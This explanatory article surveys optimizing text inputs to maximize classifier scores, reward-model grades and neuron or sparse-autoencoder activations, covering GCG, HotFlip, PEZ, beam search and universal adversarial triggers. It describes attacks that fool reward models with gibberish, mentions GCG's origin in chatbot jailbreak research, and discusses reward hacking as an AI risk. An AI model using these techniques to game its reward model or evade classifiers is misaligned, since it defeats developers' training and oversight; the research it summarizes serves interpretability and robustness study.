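# Optimized inputs for text classifiers, reward models and language model features

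## Background: what it means to optimize a text for a score

Activation maximization means changing the input to a trained neural network, without changing the network itself, to make one chosen number as large as possible. The number may be an output of the network or a value computed inside it. The method became familiar through image models, where the result is a picture. With text models, the result is a string of words, word fragments and symbols, and the number might be the probability that a review is favourable, a grade for a chatbot's answer, or the activity of a single unit inside the network.

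Optimizing a text for a score can produce a reasonable answer or a string that is no answer at all. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tried every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" on ten reward models, which are networks that grade answers as a stand-in for human judges. One of the ten gave its highest score to "LOVE". Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran a search against another reward model and got scraps of several languages mixed with computer code, which scored far above answers by GPT-5. These results raise the question of whether the input that best satisfies a learned concept is an instance of that concept.

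### From text to a number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and code fragments from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build this list. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large body of text, and adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new token. In the textbook's toy text, A B D C A B E C A B, the most common pair is A B, so AB becomes a token. The most common pair is then C AB, so CAB becomes a token too. Tens of thousands of such merges give a vocabulary of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

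The resulting vocabulary has quirks that show up in optimized strings. Most common English words have their own token, usually including the preceding space, so "love" with a preceding space, "love" without one and "LOVE" can be three separate entries. In the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" is one token in the middle of a sentence but two tokens, "Any" and "how", at the start. The vocabularies that Christian and colleagues searched, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma, also contain emoji, runs of whitespace, pieces of program code and control tokens. A search program can put any of these tokens next to any other. Twelve tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 can form about 10^61 different sequences, and only a tiny fraction of them are readable sentences.

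A language model converts each token into an embedding, a vector (list of numbers) stored in a table with one row per token. In a model the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, each vector has 4,096 entries, according to the textbook chapter *Tokenizers*. About a hundred thousand token embeddings leave a 4,096-dimensional space almost entirely empty, so a vector halfway between those for "good" and "great" generally doesn't correspond to any token. This is the main difference from images, where the point between two shades of grey is also a shade of grey.

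The vectors then pass through a stack of layers that mix information between positions. In a decoder, the kind of model behind chatbots, information flows only from left to right, so only the last position can draw on the whole text, and the score is usually computed there. In the standard reward model, as described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each entry of the final layer's vector h at the last token is multiplied by a learned weight, and the score is the sum of the products.

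score = w · h + b

An answer of a thousand words ends up as one number.

Every step from the embeddings to the score is arithmetic, so a program can calculate how sensitive the score is to each number that went into it. The list of these sensitivities is the gradient. Training uses gradients to adjust the model's weights. Activation maximization holds the weights fixed and takes the gradient with respect to the input. If the input is an image, a program can then nudge every pixel in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.

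A token can't be changed by a small amount, since a position holds either "good" or "great", so the gradient can only estimate the effect of replacing it. *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) represents each position as a list with a 1 for the token that is there and a 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. The gradient with respect to that list estimates how each possible replacement at that position would change the score. These estimates extrapolate from an infinitely small change, but a swap is a much larger one, so the program still has to run the model on the promising candidates to see which of them improve the score.

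### Fluency

Such a search can produce unreadable text, so researchers need to measure how far a string has strayed from ordinary text. They do this with a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, the next word might well be "blue" or "clear" and is very unlikely to be "refrigerator". Cross-entropy is the average negative log probability that the model assigns to each token that actually comes next in a text. Perplexity is the exponential of cross-entropy.

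cross-entropy H = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token | the tokens before it)

perplexity = e^H

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, so the perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If the last token is replaced with one that has a probability of only 1/2048, its negative logarithm is 7.62, the average rises to 2.77, and the perplexity quadruples to 16.

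Real text comes out higher than this, especially in short passages, which offer little context to predict from. For 12-token slices of the Pile, a large collection of text, Thompson and colleagues report a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. The mean corresponds to a perplexity of about 40, and one standard deviation above it corresponds to 121. They treat text with a cross-entropy below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as within the ordinary range. One prompt that they optimized to make "dog" the likeliest next token, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", has a perplexity of 91. Another, which begins "canine reading Bh triv", favours "dog" much more strongly and has a perplexity of 18,840.

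The first of those prompts shows that a text can score as fluent by this measure and still mean very little. Perplexity also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so values from models with different vocabularies are not directly comparable.

### Three kinds of target

A text classifier sorts texts into predefined classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or toxic and harmless comments. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe two ways to build one. Developers can take an encoder, a language model that uses the words on both sides of each position, and train it further on labeled texts. Or they can prompt an ordinary language model with text such as "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token.

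The network first computes raw scores, called logits, and then converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. With two classes, if the logit for "positive" is 5 higher than the logit for "negative", the probability of "positive" is 0.993. If it is 10 higher, the probability is 0.99995. Once a text is plainly positive, the probability can barely rise, but the logit can keep increasing, so it matters which of the two a search maximizes. The classifier learns from the labels only to tell one class from the other. It still divides its probability between "positive" and "negative" when the input is a shopping list or a string of code fragments.

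A reward model learns from comparisons instead of labels. People look at two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, typically under guidelines about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The usual training method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two items. It supposes that each item has a hidden strength, and that A beats B with a probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of both. If one writes the strengths as e^r, where r is the score, this becomes

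P(A beats B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Training adjusts the network to make −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) small on average over the pairs. A pair that the model ranks correctly by 3 points has a loss of 0.05, while one that it ranks wrongly by 3 points has a loss of 3.05.

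The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to both changes no prediction. This is why *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cautions that a single score is not the probability that an answer is correct. The zero point also differs widely between reward models. On the "greatest thing" question, the average token scored 16.6 in one model Christian and colleagues examined and −30.4 in another.

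Comparing scores across prompts gives some information, even though the training loss also leaves the zero point free for each prompt. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled answers to many prompts and kept the top-scoring 30 percent. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each score the average score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. The subtraction doesn't change the ranking within any prompt, but the answers selected this way were less helpful. For the three reward models trained on pairs, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Still, the safest comparison is between two answers to the same prompt under the same reward model, as in the comparison between gibberish and GPT-5.

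Some newer reward models, called *generative* reward models, write a critique of the answer and then derive a score from the critique. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both these and conventional reward models.

The remaining targets are inside a network, and nobody assigned them a meaning in advance. A neuron is a single unit in one of the network's layers, and its activation is a number that depends on the text. Thompson and colleagues noted in 2024 that neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. They studied one neuron in the language model Pythia-12B whose activations above 5 come almost exclusively from phrases such as "for example", while its lower activations come from a wide mix of other text.

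Researchers therefore also look for features, meaning directions in a layer's activations that respond to some pattern in the text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that finds such directions by learning to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the coefficients a at zero for any given text.

Each dictionary entry d is an SAE latent, and a search can maximize its coefficient a. A neuron or latent has no label to check the resulting string against. A researcher has to infer its concept from the texts that activate it, and the optimized string becomes part of that evidence.

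### Highest-scoring, typical and slightly altered inputs

Imagine a very crude sentiment classifier that adds a point for every "excellent" in a text and takes one away for every "dreadful". On ordinary reviews that use either word it might do fairly well. Three quite different texts could all serve as examples of what it counts as positive:

- "The food was excellent and we stayed until closing" scores 1. It is a typical positive review, and one finds such texts by collecting what people write.
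- "Excellent", nine times over, scores 9, which is the most that any nine-word text can get. No reviewer writes this, and one finds it by maximizing the score.
- "The food was dreadful, excellent excellent" scores 1, where "The food was dreadful" scored −1. It is still a complaint, and one finds it by looking for a small edit that flips the verdict.

Accuracy figures describe how a classifier does on typical texts, so they do not show what its highest-scoring text will look like. Small edits produce texts that are still close to ordinary ones, but they can also change the score greatly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies in which adding the word "Solution", or a single colon, led language models acting as judges to give high marks regardless of the quality of the answer. The term "adversarial example" can refer to either kind of input. It often means a slightly altered text, but Zhang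 and colleagues use it for whole strings of gibberish.

Nobody can try every possible text longer than a single token, so a published optimized string is the best that one search found, and a better one may exist. The top dataset example, which is the passage in a collection of text that most activates a neuron or feature, is real writing but may not be typical. Thompson and colleagues warn that the prompts that most activate a neuron can mislead when they do not represent its usual behaviour.

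### The connection to AI risk

People concerned with AI risk care about the highest-scoring input because developers use reward models as training targets. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Christian and colleagues describe reward models as the most direct encoding of human values in AI systems, and Lambert calls them proxy objectives. The worry is that a capable system pursuing a learned notion of value would push it to its extreme, which might resemble the gibberish more than "love". Milder versions of this problem are familiar. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton that true quality declines predictably as training moves a model further from its starting point. Developers usually include a penalty for drifting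 too far, but Zhang and colleagues switched it off for their attack. Their strings are therefore much stronger evidence about the reward model's extremes than about what a chatbot would write after ordinary training.

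## How a program searches for a high-scoring string

OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10^47 different strings of ten tokens. A program that scored a billion strings per second would need more than 10^30 years to try them all. A program also can't move from one token to another in small steps, as it could with the pixels of an image. Programs that search for text therefore have to use the gradient indirectly or do without it.

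### Scoring every token

If the string is only one token long, a program can score every possible token, as Christian and colleagues did with their ten reward models. They took the idea from a programmer who had pointed out that there are only about four billion floating-point numbers of the common size, so a mathematical function can be tested on all of them. Sorting the tokens by score gives a complete ranking. The top token is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token answer to that prompt under that model, and the same run also finds the lowest-scoring one.

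Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as answers get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives 16 billion two-token answers and 2 × 10^15 three-token answers. Exhaustive search is still useful for trying every token at one position in a longer text while the rest stays fixed.

### Predicting the effect of a swap

A string of 12 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary has about 600,000 neighbours that differ from it in one token. A program could run the model on each of them, but it would have to repeat this after every swap. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to rank the neighbours with much less computation. It uses one run of the model and one gradient calculation to estimate the effect of every possible replacement. The paper applies this method to a character-level news classifier, looking for small edits that change the predicted category. In one item about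 the Soweto township, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a capital P changed the prediction from "World", at 57 percent, to "Sci/Tech", at 95 percent.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, apply the estimate to embeddings:

predicted gain = (new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The program takes the gradient with respect to the embedding at one position, and the dot means that it multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The formula assumes that the slope of the score at the current token stays the same all the way to the new one. The program ranks all the replacements at a position by computing this sum for each vocabulary entry. In the models that Wallace and colleagues studied, this took less computation than running the model once.

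A small example shows how the estimate can fail. Suppose embeddings have two entries, x and y, and the score is 2x + y − x². The current token is at (0, 0). The sensitivity to x is 2 − 2x, which is 2 there, and the sensitivity to y is 1, so the gradient is (2, 1). The program can choose among four other tokens.

| New token | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
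| (3, −1) | 5 | −4 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 2 |

The token with the highest predicted gain, (3, −1), is the worst of the four. The estimate leaves out the term −x², which is negligible near zero but lowers the score by 9 points at x = 3. The estimate is still useful for making a shortlist. If the program computes the true scores of the two tokens with the highest predictions, it finds that (3, −1) lowers the score and (1, 1) raises it by 2, which is the best swap available.

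### Greedy token-swap search

Greedy token-swap search is built on this combination of estimates and true scores. Its best-known form, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), comes from research on attacks that get around the safety training of chatbots, but it works for any target that has a gradient. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a procedure that comes down to these steps:

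1. Start from a string of fixed length, for example random tokens.
2. Run the model and calculate the gradient at every position.
3. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the highest predicted gain.
4. Make a batch of new strings. For each one, pick a position at random and put in a random token from that position's shortlist.
5. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the string with the best true score.
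6. Go back to step 2 and repeat for a set number of rounds.

Step 5 takes most of the computation. Thompson and colleagues used shortlists of 512 tokens, 32 new strings for each current string and 300 rounds. They worked on eight strings at once, so a full search scored 76,800 candidates and took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. In their rough experience, the search settles faster with shorter shortlists but has more room to improve later with longer ones. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which uses the method to find the input that produced a given output, reports 700 rounds of 700 candidates, or roughly 490,700 runs of the model.

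Small differences between versions can matter. In the plain procedure, the best string of the batch replaces the current one even if it scores lower, but the pseudocode in *GPT, But Backwards* accepts a swap only if it improves the score. Christian and colleagues adapted GCG to search for multi-token answers that a reward model scores very high or very low. Because the program swaps tokens but never adds or removes any, they had to choose the length in advance. With answers of two to five tokens, the original algorithm tended to cycle through the same answers, so they had to modify it.

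How much the gradient contributes is unclear. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) reports a test on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model. The researchers took strings from earlier searches, tried 64 swaps from shortlists of 1,024 tokens, and recorded which swaps raised the activation. Tokens near the top of the shortlist were hardly more likely to raise it than tokens near the bottom, though they accounted for a disproportionate share of the large gains. When the researchers drew replacements from the language model's predictions instead, many of those that raised the activation ranked poorly by gradient. The tokens that ranked worst were mostly punctuation and formatting.

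In *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models*, Williams, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) compared GCG with a search that picks replacements at random from the vocabulary. Each search looked for a text that fits a given picture, scored by CLIP, a model that rates how well a text and an image match. Both ran for 3,000 rounds and came close to their best result within the first 25. The images generated from their texts were of about the same quality, and the researchers ask why GCG's gradient makes so little difference. At least on this task, much of GCG's success seems to come from trying many swaps and keeping the best.

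### Blending tokens with Gumbel-softmax

A program can also fill a position with a blend of tokens, say 50 percent "good", 30 percent "great" and 20 percent "fine". The model receives the weighted average of their embeddings, and the program can adjust the weights gradually, much as it would adjust the pixels in an image. By the end of the search, each blend must become a single token.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, chose their method after ruling out simpler ones. When they optimized the vectors freely, the results were far from any word, with an average cosine similarity of 0.24 to the nearest real embedding (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). If a program instead optimizes the weights in a blend of token embeddings without restriction, some weights become very large or negative, so the model receives input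 unlike anything in its training. The softmax function prevents this by making all the weights positive and their sum 1, but the best blend may still be spread over many tokens.

The Gumbel-softmax method therefore adds random noise and a temperature:

weights = softmax((log p + g) / τ)

Here p is the list of current weights, g contains a fresh random number for each token, and τ is the temperature. Without the noise, a lower temperature exaggerates the differences between the weights. In the blend above, "good" has 50 percent at a temperature of 1, 66 percent at 0.5 and 99.4 percent at 0.1. The noise follows a distribution that gives "good" the largest weight 50 percent of the time, "great" 30 percent and "fine" 20 percent, so the program keeps trying alternatives. As the program slowly lowers the temperature, the input changes from a broad blend to nearly a single token.

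Poerner and colleagues tried this on Imaginet, a small network trained on 566,435 image captions, and compared the results with the five-word caption passages that most activated each target. The optimized strings reached significantly higher activations in both the language and visual parts of the network. For one neuron, the best passage, "pizza a sandwich and appetizers", had an activation of 48.4, while the search found "fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas", with 64.5. The misspelling comes from the network's dictionary. Without the noise and the temperature, optimized strings did worse than the caption passages.

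### The attempt to make BERT "dream"

Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, used the same method on BERT, a much more complex encoder that Google released in 2018. They looked through a large collection of sentences for the ten that most activated a given neuron, and started each run from one of them. Since the program was free to change the words, they expected the final activation to be at least as high as the starting one. In one successful run, the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570 while the sentence turned into gibberish. Other runs ended with a lower activation than they started with. This still happened, though less often, when the program could change only one word.

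Because only one word could change, the researchers could also score every token in that position and see what the search had missed. In one case the best token was "hands", but the blend gave it a very low weight early on. As the temperature fell, the program ruled out more and more tokens and could no longer return to "hands". It was left with the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron strongly. The gradient measures how the score would change if the blend contained slightly more of a token, which can be very different from how well the token would score on its own.

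Another neuron responded strongly to the word "for". Bäuerle and Wexler found that the tokens with the most similar embeddings barely activated it, and none would have ranked among the thirty most activating tokens in that position. When a token activates a neuron strongly but its neighbors in embedding space barely do, the gradient near those neighbors doesn't help a program find the token.

The researchers also ran an easier test to see whether their method worked at all. They fed BERT a sentence, saved the activations of an entire layer, and then tried to reproduce those activations starting from a random sentence of the same length. This worked fairly well. For early layers, the search recovered most of the original words. For later layers, it replaced some of them with words of related meaning, such as "interests" for "duties" and "venues" for "sites", and replaced "and", "for" and the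 commas with seemingly random tokens. The researchers concluded that the approach had no major conceptual flaw. The easier test probably worked better because a whole layer supplies hundreds of numbers per token, which together indicate how each word should change, whereas a single neuron supplies only one number.

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) uses a different technique to recover text from the internal states of decoder models, one position at a time. The program adjusts a free vector until the model's internal state matches the saved one. It then looks up the nearest real tokens, runs the model on each in order of distance, and accepts the first that reproduces the state. Rare word fragments and tokens with many close neighbours take the longest. A matching state confirms that the program has found the right token, but a search for the highest score has no equivalent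 check.

### Projecting vectors onto tokens

Replacing a free vector with the nearest token is called projection. Projecting only at the end of the search tends to lower the score. *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which this made well-optimized vectors perform much worse. Projecting after every step can leave the search stuck. Suppose that two tokens lie at 0 and 1 on a line, and that each gradient step moves 0.2 to the right. The program moves from 0 to 0.2, projection returns it to 0, and this repeats every round.

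Wen and colleagues propose a method called PEZ, which keeps a record of the unprojected position so that small steps add up instead of being lost. In each round it projects the vector to the nearest token, calculates the gradient there, and applies the step to the unprojected vector. In the example, the vector moves to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.6 the nearest token is the one at 1, so the program calculates the next gradient at that token.

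PEZ needs only one run of the model and one gradient calculation per round, compared with hundreds of runs for GCG. Wen and colleagues used 3,000 rounds to find eight-token descriptions of pictures. The strings mixed non-words with relevant words, such as "milkyway" and "campfire" for a picture that shows both. When Williams and colleagues compared the two methods, PEZ improved more slowly than GCG and jumped back and forth between good and bad strings, so the program had to save the best one. But PEZ covered a wider range of strings, and its strings led to images closer to the original. GCG still did slightly better on the CLIP score, which both methods were maximizing. PEZ also fails at the task GCG was invented for, so a method that does well on one kind of target may do poorly on another.

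### Beam search

In beam search, a program builds the string from left to right. It keeps a fixed number of partial strings, extends each with several next tokens that the language model predicts are likely, scores the results, and keeps the best for the next round. Cardoso and colleagues ran a version with 128 partial strings, 32 extensions of each and 10 rounds, or about 41,000 candidates in total. The method needs no gradients. It is fast because a single run of the model both scores a string and predicts its next token.

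Beam search's weakness is that it can't change earlier tokens. Cardoso and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a latent that responds only to the token "foo" and is measured at the last position. A search that can only append tokens will produce "foo foo foo", even if a different text before a single "foo" would have activated the latent more strongly. In their tests on 486 latents, GCG found the higher activation for 56 percent and beam search for 44 percent. GCG did better in early layers and beam search in the last ones. Their method combines the two.

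Beam search also favors readable text, because it adds only tokens that are likely according to the language model. Other methods can favor readable text by subtracting a penalty for low fluency from the score.

### Training a model to produce high scorers

All the methods so far search for one string at a time. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a second language model to write strings that a reward model scores highly. In each round of this reinforcement learning, the second model writes eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the reward model scores them. The program then compares every answer with the others for the same prompt:

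advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If a group of answers has an average score of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, an answer that scores 8 has an advantage of 1.5. Training makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. The program needs only the scores, so it works without access to the reward model's internals. It can also handle answers of up to 2,048 tokens, a length at which swapping single tokens would be very slow.

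A language model normally writes sentences, which would confine the search to ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by replacing each token with a different one before passing the text to the reward model. In one version, they shuffled the vocabulary at random once and used the same shuffle throughout. The language model starts out writing normal answers, but the reward model receives gibberish from the first round, and training gradually finds gibberish that scores well.

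### A found string gives only a lower bound

If a search finds a string that scores 10, the maximum is at least 10 but could be higher. Repeated searches suggest that single runs often fall well short of the maximum. Thompson and colleagues searched 60 times for strings that activate their "for example" neuron, with a different random start each time. The best run reached an activation of 10.2, and the worst reached only 2.4. This neuron responds to a wide mix of text at activations below 5, so someone who had made only the worst run could easily have missed what it mainly responds to.

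Different starting points are only part of the reason. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same string, the final activations typically differed by 20 percent of the highest value found in a large collection of text. Their own search method beat GCG on 70.4 percent of the 486 latents, and GCG did better on most of the others, so each method missed the maximum on many latents.

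A search can get stuck when an improvement requires two swaps at once. Thompson and colleagues give the example of an important two-token word. If the search also rewards fluency, replacing either token alone produces a broken word and a worse score, even if replacing both would help. A 12-token string has about 600,000 possible single swaps but about 170 billion double swaps, so a program can test only a tiny share of the double swaps.

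The best score a search finds is only a lower bound on the highest possible score, which matters most when the search returns something sensible. If it returns gibberish with a high score, running the model on that string confirms the score, and a better search would not change the finding. A fitting word or a readable phrase is weaker evidence, because the program may have missed gibberish that scores higher, or may never have looked for any. When Zhang and colleagues gave their reward model strings of 2,048 random tokens, the average score was −3.4, which alone would suggest that the model reliably rejects gibberish. Their trained search then found gibberish with an average score of +43.8.

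## Sentiment and toxicity classifiers

### What training on labels rewards

Training adjusts a classifier to reduce the loss, −log p(correct label), averaged over the labeled texts. Any pattern that helps predict the label lowers the loss, even if it has little to do with what people mean by "positive" or "toxic". If "dull" appears mostly in unfavorable film reviews, a classifier can lower its loss by treating the word as evidence that a review is unfavorable. This works for "the plot is dull" but fails for "never dull", which adds little to the average loss if the training reviews contain few such phrases.

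A lexical shortcut is reliance on a word that goes with a label in the training data, whatever the sentence says. A common measure of how closely a word and a label go together is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The PMI is zero if the word is as common under that label as in the data overall, and log 2, or 0.69, if it is twice as common. "Wonderful" has a high PMI with positive reviews because it usually expresses praise, so a high PMI alone doesn't prove that a word is an unreliable cue. But the classifier can misclassify a sentence that contains the word if the association doesn't hold there.

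### Universal triggers

Wallace and colleagues looked for short strings that change a classifier's verdict on almost any text they precede. They called these universal triggers. The search minimizes an average:

(1/N) · Σ loss(target label, classifier's output for trigger + review i)

To turn positive predictions into negative ones, the program uses N positive reviews and sets the target label to "negative". It starts from "the the the" and picks replacements with the HotFlip estimate. Averaging over the reviews favours words that push the classifier toward "negative" in nearly any review, whereas a search against a single review could exploit some quirk of its wording.

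The search returned "zoning tapping fiennes". Putting those words in front of positive reviews cut the classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 percent. For negative reviews, "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut accuracy from 86.6 to 23.6 percent. Longer triggers reduced accuracy further. On positive reviews, accuracy was 46 percent with a one-word trigger and 13 percent with a ten-word trigger.

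The researchers had removed sentiment words from the search vocabulary to avoid what they called degenerate triggers, such as "amazing" in front of a negative review. "Zoning tapping fiennes" is therefore the best trigger the program found among words that carry no obvious opinion, so it doesn't show that the classifier relies only on meaningless words to detect negative sentiment.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of search on the same film reviews, and its triggers are full of sentiment words.

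| Trigger | Origin | Accuracy on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 91.0% |
| "bad much characters" | frequent words in negative reviews | 38.1% |
| "bad bad bad" | the researchers' own guess | 37.8% |
| "pointless sooooo lifeless" | best of a random sample | 11.3% |
| "sucks lifeless lifeless" | gradient search | 8.6% |

The search did much better than the obvious guess, though picking the best of a random sample did nearly as well. Arockiaraj and colleagues then required the trigger to read like a phrase. They allowed only common sequences of word types, such as adverb, adjective, noun, and penalized triggers to which GPT-2 assigned low probability. The resulting triggers included "irredeemably disgusting garbage" for positive reviews and "wondrously radiant vitality" for negative ones. Accuracy fell as low as 4 percent on positive reviews and 12 percent on negative ones. A restriction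 can't make the best possible trigger stronger, so the unrestricted search must have missed better triggers than "sucks lifeless lifeless".

*Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text-generating network to find triggers closer to natural English than earlier ones. These triggers still reduced classifiers' accuracy, and people found them harder to spot.

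If a classifier labels warm praise negative because "irredeemably disgusting garbage" comes before it, that may not be a mistake. A person reading the same text would have to decide which part to believe, and could plausibly answer "negative". The phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" gives a reader no such reason to change their answer.

The readable trigger did not work on some reviews, including one that called a film "frustrating and still oddly likable" and another that listed several faults before a "but". Arockiaraj and colleagues suspect that the classifier gives more weight to what follows "but" or "still". They base this on a handful of examples, but if they are right, the classifier has learned something about how sentences work in addition to a list of words.

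### Triggers that come straight from the training data

The connection between triggers and training data is clearest in another task, natural language inference, where a classifier decides whether the first of two sentences implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. Wallace and colleagues found that putting "nobody" in front of the second sentence made one classifier label 99.43 percent of entailment pairs as contradictions. "Nobody" has the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI) with "contradiction" of any word in the dataset.

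The researchers then skipped the search and took words with a high PMI directly from the data. Putting "tv" in front lowered accuracy on entailment pairs from about 89 percent to 1.45 percent, and "naked" lowered it to 3.77 percent. Neither word contradicts anything, but most sentences containing them in the data were labeled as contradictions.

Triggers aimed at "entailment" mostly failed. Wallace and colleagues suspect that the classifiers predict entailment when the two sentences share many words, and a fixed trigger can't increase the overlap for every pair. Relying on overlap would also be a shortcut, but a search for universal triggers would miss it because it doesn't depend on particular words.

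### Inputs built from the classifier alone

A trigger has to outweigh the text of a real review. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *MINIMAL*, used no reviews and searched more directly for the text a classifier scores as most positive. Their program started from a row of "the" and swapped words to raise the classifier's confidence in one class. They call the results class impressions.

One positive impression reads "energizes energizes captivated energizes enthrall eye-catching captivating aptitude artistry passion". A negative one begins "spiritless ill-constructed ill-conceived ill-fitting" and later includes "bottom-rung" and "woe-is-me". Another includes "direct-to-video", which is an insult mainly in film reviews. The impressions are lists of keywords with no grammar, but it is easy to tell the positive ones from the negative ones.

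The same method gave very different results for tasks that involve two sentences. For entailment, the program paired a first sentence that began "gecko robed abroad teetotalers blonds" with a second that began "civilization va physical supersonic". Singla and colleagues also tested a paraphrase classifier, which accepted one pair that had no words or topic in common. The researchers argue that a single sentence, or even the word "love", can be typical of positive reviews, whereas no sentence is typical of entailment. Entailment is a relation between two sentences, so piling up suitable words can't produce an example of it. The sentiment results may therefore be readable as much because the concept is simple as because the classifier is good.

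Singla and colleagues also ranked words by PMI. The impressions contained some of the highest-ranked words, including "beautifully" and "wonderful" for positive reviews and "dull" and "worst" for negative ones. But on average, the words in the impressions ranked only at the 74th percentile for positive reviews and the 78th for negative ones. One possible reason is that the classifier used word embeddings trained on other text, so it could treat a rare word like a more common word with a similar meaning. But the researchers' formula also pulls the PMI of rare words toward zero, so the averages don't show whether this explanation is right.

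Singla and colleagues then searched for triggers using the impressions in place of real reviews. They, too, removed sentiment words from the vocabulary, but the filter evidently missed some, because the search returned "useless endurance useless". This trigger cut accuracy on positive reviews from 93.6 to 9.6 percent. On a second classifier, trained on the same reviews but with different embeddings, accuracy fell from 86.2 to 32 percent.

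### Removing words instead of adding them

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, approached the problem from the other side with a method called input reduction. It starts from a real text and repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the prediction:

importance of a word = p(predicted label | full text) − p(predicted label | text without the word)

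The program stops removing words just before the prediction would change. The words that remain are not always the essential ones. In a test where a model answers questions about a paragraph, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across three tasks, the average reduced input was between 1.5 and 2.3 words long.

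People could not do the same on the question-answering task, where their scores fell from 80.6 with full questions to 31.7 with reduced ones. When Feng and colleagues showed people a reduced text beside one with words deleted at random, they preferred each about half the time in most of the tests.

The main experiments covered entailment and questions about paragraphs and pictures. The paper reports similar results for sentiment but gives no figures. Sentiment is also a weaker demonstration, because a review reduced to "wonderful" is still plainly positive, whereas a question reduced to "did" is unanswerable.

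Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence. Training shows a classifier only texts that have a correct label, so nothing teaches it to lower its confidence when a text no longer supports any label. Stopping training earlier didn't help. They had more success with extra training that rewarded two things at once:

log p(correct label) on normal texts + λ · entropy of the predictions on reduced texts

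Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and λ sets its weight. After the extra training, accuracy on normal texts was the same or slightly better, and the average length of reduced questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The Tesla question now shrank to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not produce this improvement. People still scored only 51.6 on the new reduced questions, so the extra training only partly fixed the problem.

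### Harmless sentences scored as toxic

A toxicity filter that relies on a shortcut can silence the people it is supposed to protect. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a toxicity classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to "I am a gay man".

The training data explain why. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of toxic comments but only 0.5 percent of all comments, which gives a PMI of log 6, or 1.8. In the researchers' test sample, 9.6 percent of comments were toxic. If the same share holds for the training data, Bayes' rule gives

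p(toxic | "gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

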